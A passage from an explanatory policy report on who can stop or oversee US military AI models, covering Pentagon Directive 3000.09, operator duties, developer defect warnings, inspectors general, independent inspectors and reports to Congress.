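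| Model that analyzes Americans' location records | No | No |

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the officials who must approve a weapon before development. The Deputy Secretary can waive the approvals for urgent military need. Developers have no formal role in the review, and every member of the working group that advises the reviewers must be a government employee or on active duty.

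The directive does leave the military dependent on developers for some corrections. Before a reviewed weapon goes into use, tests must show that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Reprogramming a language model can mean training it further, which the military may be unable to do without the developer.

#### Where the definitions fall short

Models like Claude mostly fall outside the directive, because staff use them for analysis rather than to fire weapons. Asaro pointed to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to produce long lists of targets for a person to approve. He said these systems automate targeting, even if they don't meet a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves each target after a few seconds can stop the attack but has little basis for deciding whether to.

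*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A bill before the U.S. Congress would move in that direction. The directive covers weapons that "select and engage" targets by themselves, while the bill covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. The bill's wording would also cover a weapon system that only identifies targets.

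Some weapons can already act fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander could change how such a weapon behaves without new software. The Pentagon's directive requires new approval for this change, but a developer outside the network couldn't detect it.

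#### Was it revised in 2026?

Trump's June memorandum gave the Department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, and the Department does not appear to have published it since, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain rules that the public and most of a developer's staff will never see.

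### Alternatives to a developer's switch

Several other people could stop a military model, or warn someone who can.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's duty to stop a faulty model | Partly in place for weapons, with more proposed | Does not stop a use that commanders want |
| Developer's duty to warn of defects | A general safety clause exists, and Congress is considering AI reporting programs | Nobody has to act on the warning |
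| Inspectors general | In place | Can investigate but not order a shutdown |
| Cleared independent inspectors | None dedicated to military AI models | Would need access that the Department might refuse |
| Reports to Congress | In place for some autonomous weapons | Slow, and dependent on what the Department reports |

#### A duty on the operator

The directive gives operators a way to stop a weapon but says little about when they must use it. A stricter rule could name an officer responsible for each deployed model and set limits in advance. For example, if the model misidentified more than 2% of vehicles in a weekly sample, the officer would have to withdraw it from target analysis until someone had retested it. With the limit already set, a junior officer wouldn't have to argue with a commander who found the model useful.

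On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would require ways for human operators to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. Systems would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

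An officer will hesitate to stop a model if nobody remembers how to do its work by hand. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", a question that matters for shutdowns as much as for training.

A duty to stop a malfunctioning model would not help if the model worked as intended in a surveillance program that senior officials had ordered. Military personnel must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a program that government lawyers have approved will rarely look clearly unlawful to the person using the model.

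#### Urgent defect warnings

A developer could send a warning across the air gap much more easily than the military could send its prompts out. The developer would name the affected version, describe the error and include a few prompts that trigger it. Staff inside the network could run those prompts in minutes to confirm the fault, which would also protect the Department against a developer that exaggerated a fault to put pressure on it.

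Delivery is harder because a developer that works through an integrator may not know which units have the faulty version. The Department would need a central office that knew, and someone on duty at all hours with the authority to act.

A standard clause in many defense contracts already requires companies to report certain safety defects within 72 hours of learning about them. The Department wrote it with equipment in mind, and a company could argue that a general-purpose language model isn't part of a covered system. A contract for a model could remove the doubt by listing the faults the developer must report.

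The House Armed Services Committee has proposed an AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program for the Department, and the Senate draft includes a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A repository is useful for finding patterns, but urgent warnings also have to reach units that have not yet had a problem.

#### Inspectors general

The Department's inspector general can already investigate its classified programs. A cleared OpenAI engineer who saw a model used illegally could report it to the inspector general, and federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for reporting violations of law or serious dangers to public safety. That protection applies less clearly to reporting a use that breaches a usage policy but is otherwise legal.

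An inspector general can read the prompts and interview the staff, which no developer has been able to do with Claude on these networks, but can only recommend that a program stop. The Secretary can block an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, though Congress must then be told. The President can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did with the Department's and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

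#### Cleared independent inspectors

Inspectors from outside the Department could have access and be more independent. The nearest American example is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members have clearances and review counterterrorism programs. In 2014 the board concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the program in its existing form the following year. A similar body for military AI could examine prompts, model versions and data sources together to judge whether thousands of harmless-looking requests added up to mass surveillance.

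Such a body can be fragile. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed three of its members. It also has no power to stop a program, and its remit is limited to counterterrorism. Inspectors of military AI would need a broader remit, engineers who understood the models, and a right to see records without waiting for the Department to select which ones.

The Department's testing office is better suited to finding faults. The Senate draft would make it responsible for checking that the systems work as expected against a realistic enemy. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office also doesn't assess whether a system that works should be used in a particular way.

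#### Reporting to Congress

Congress already receives some information about autonomous weapons. The Department must notify lawmakers of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and report each year on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 added a policy on waivers, according to LawAI, a research institute. Legislative text published by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Department to explain each waiver within 30 days and state how long it will last. A weapon could therefore be used under a waiver for a month before Congress heard about it.

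These reports follow the directive's definition of a weapon, so they would not cover a surveillance program. One bill now before the U.S. Congress is broader. It covers contracts to train, host, integrate or supply a model for the Department, so it would reach cloud providers and integrators as well as developers. Liang says the Senate committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the congressional efforts leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

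None of the 2027 rules had become law by December 8, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House committee's earlier version gave the Pentagon more freedom than the Senate's version, and the final act may not keep the Senate's requirements.

Congress can cut off a program's money, which no inspector or developer can do. It did this in 2003 to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search for terrorists in huge collections of personal data. But Congress allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and in 2006 National Journal reported that parts of the project had moved to an office at the National Security Agency under new names. Members of Congress would need someone with access to the classified systems to tell them whether a program they had stopped was still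 running.
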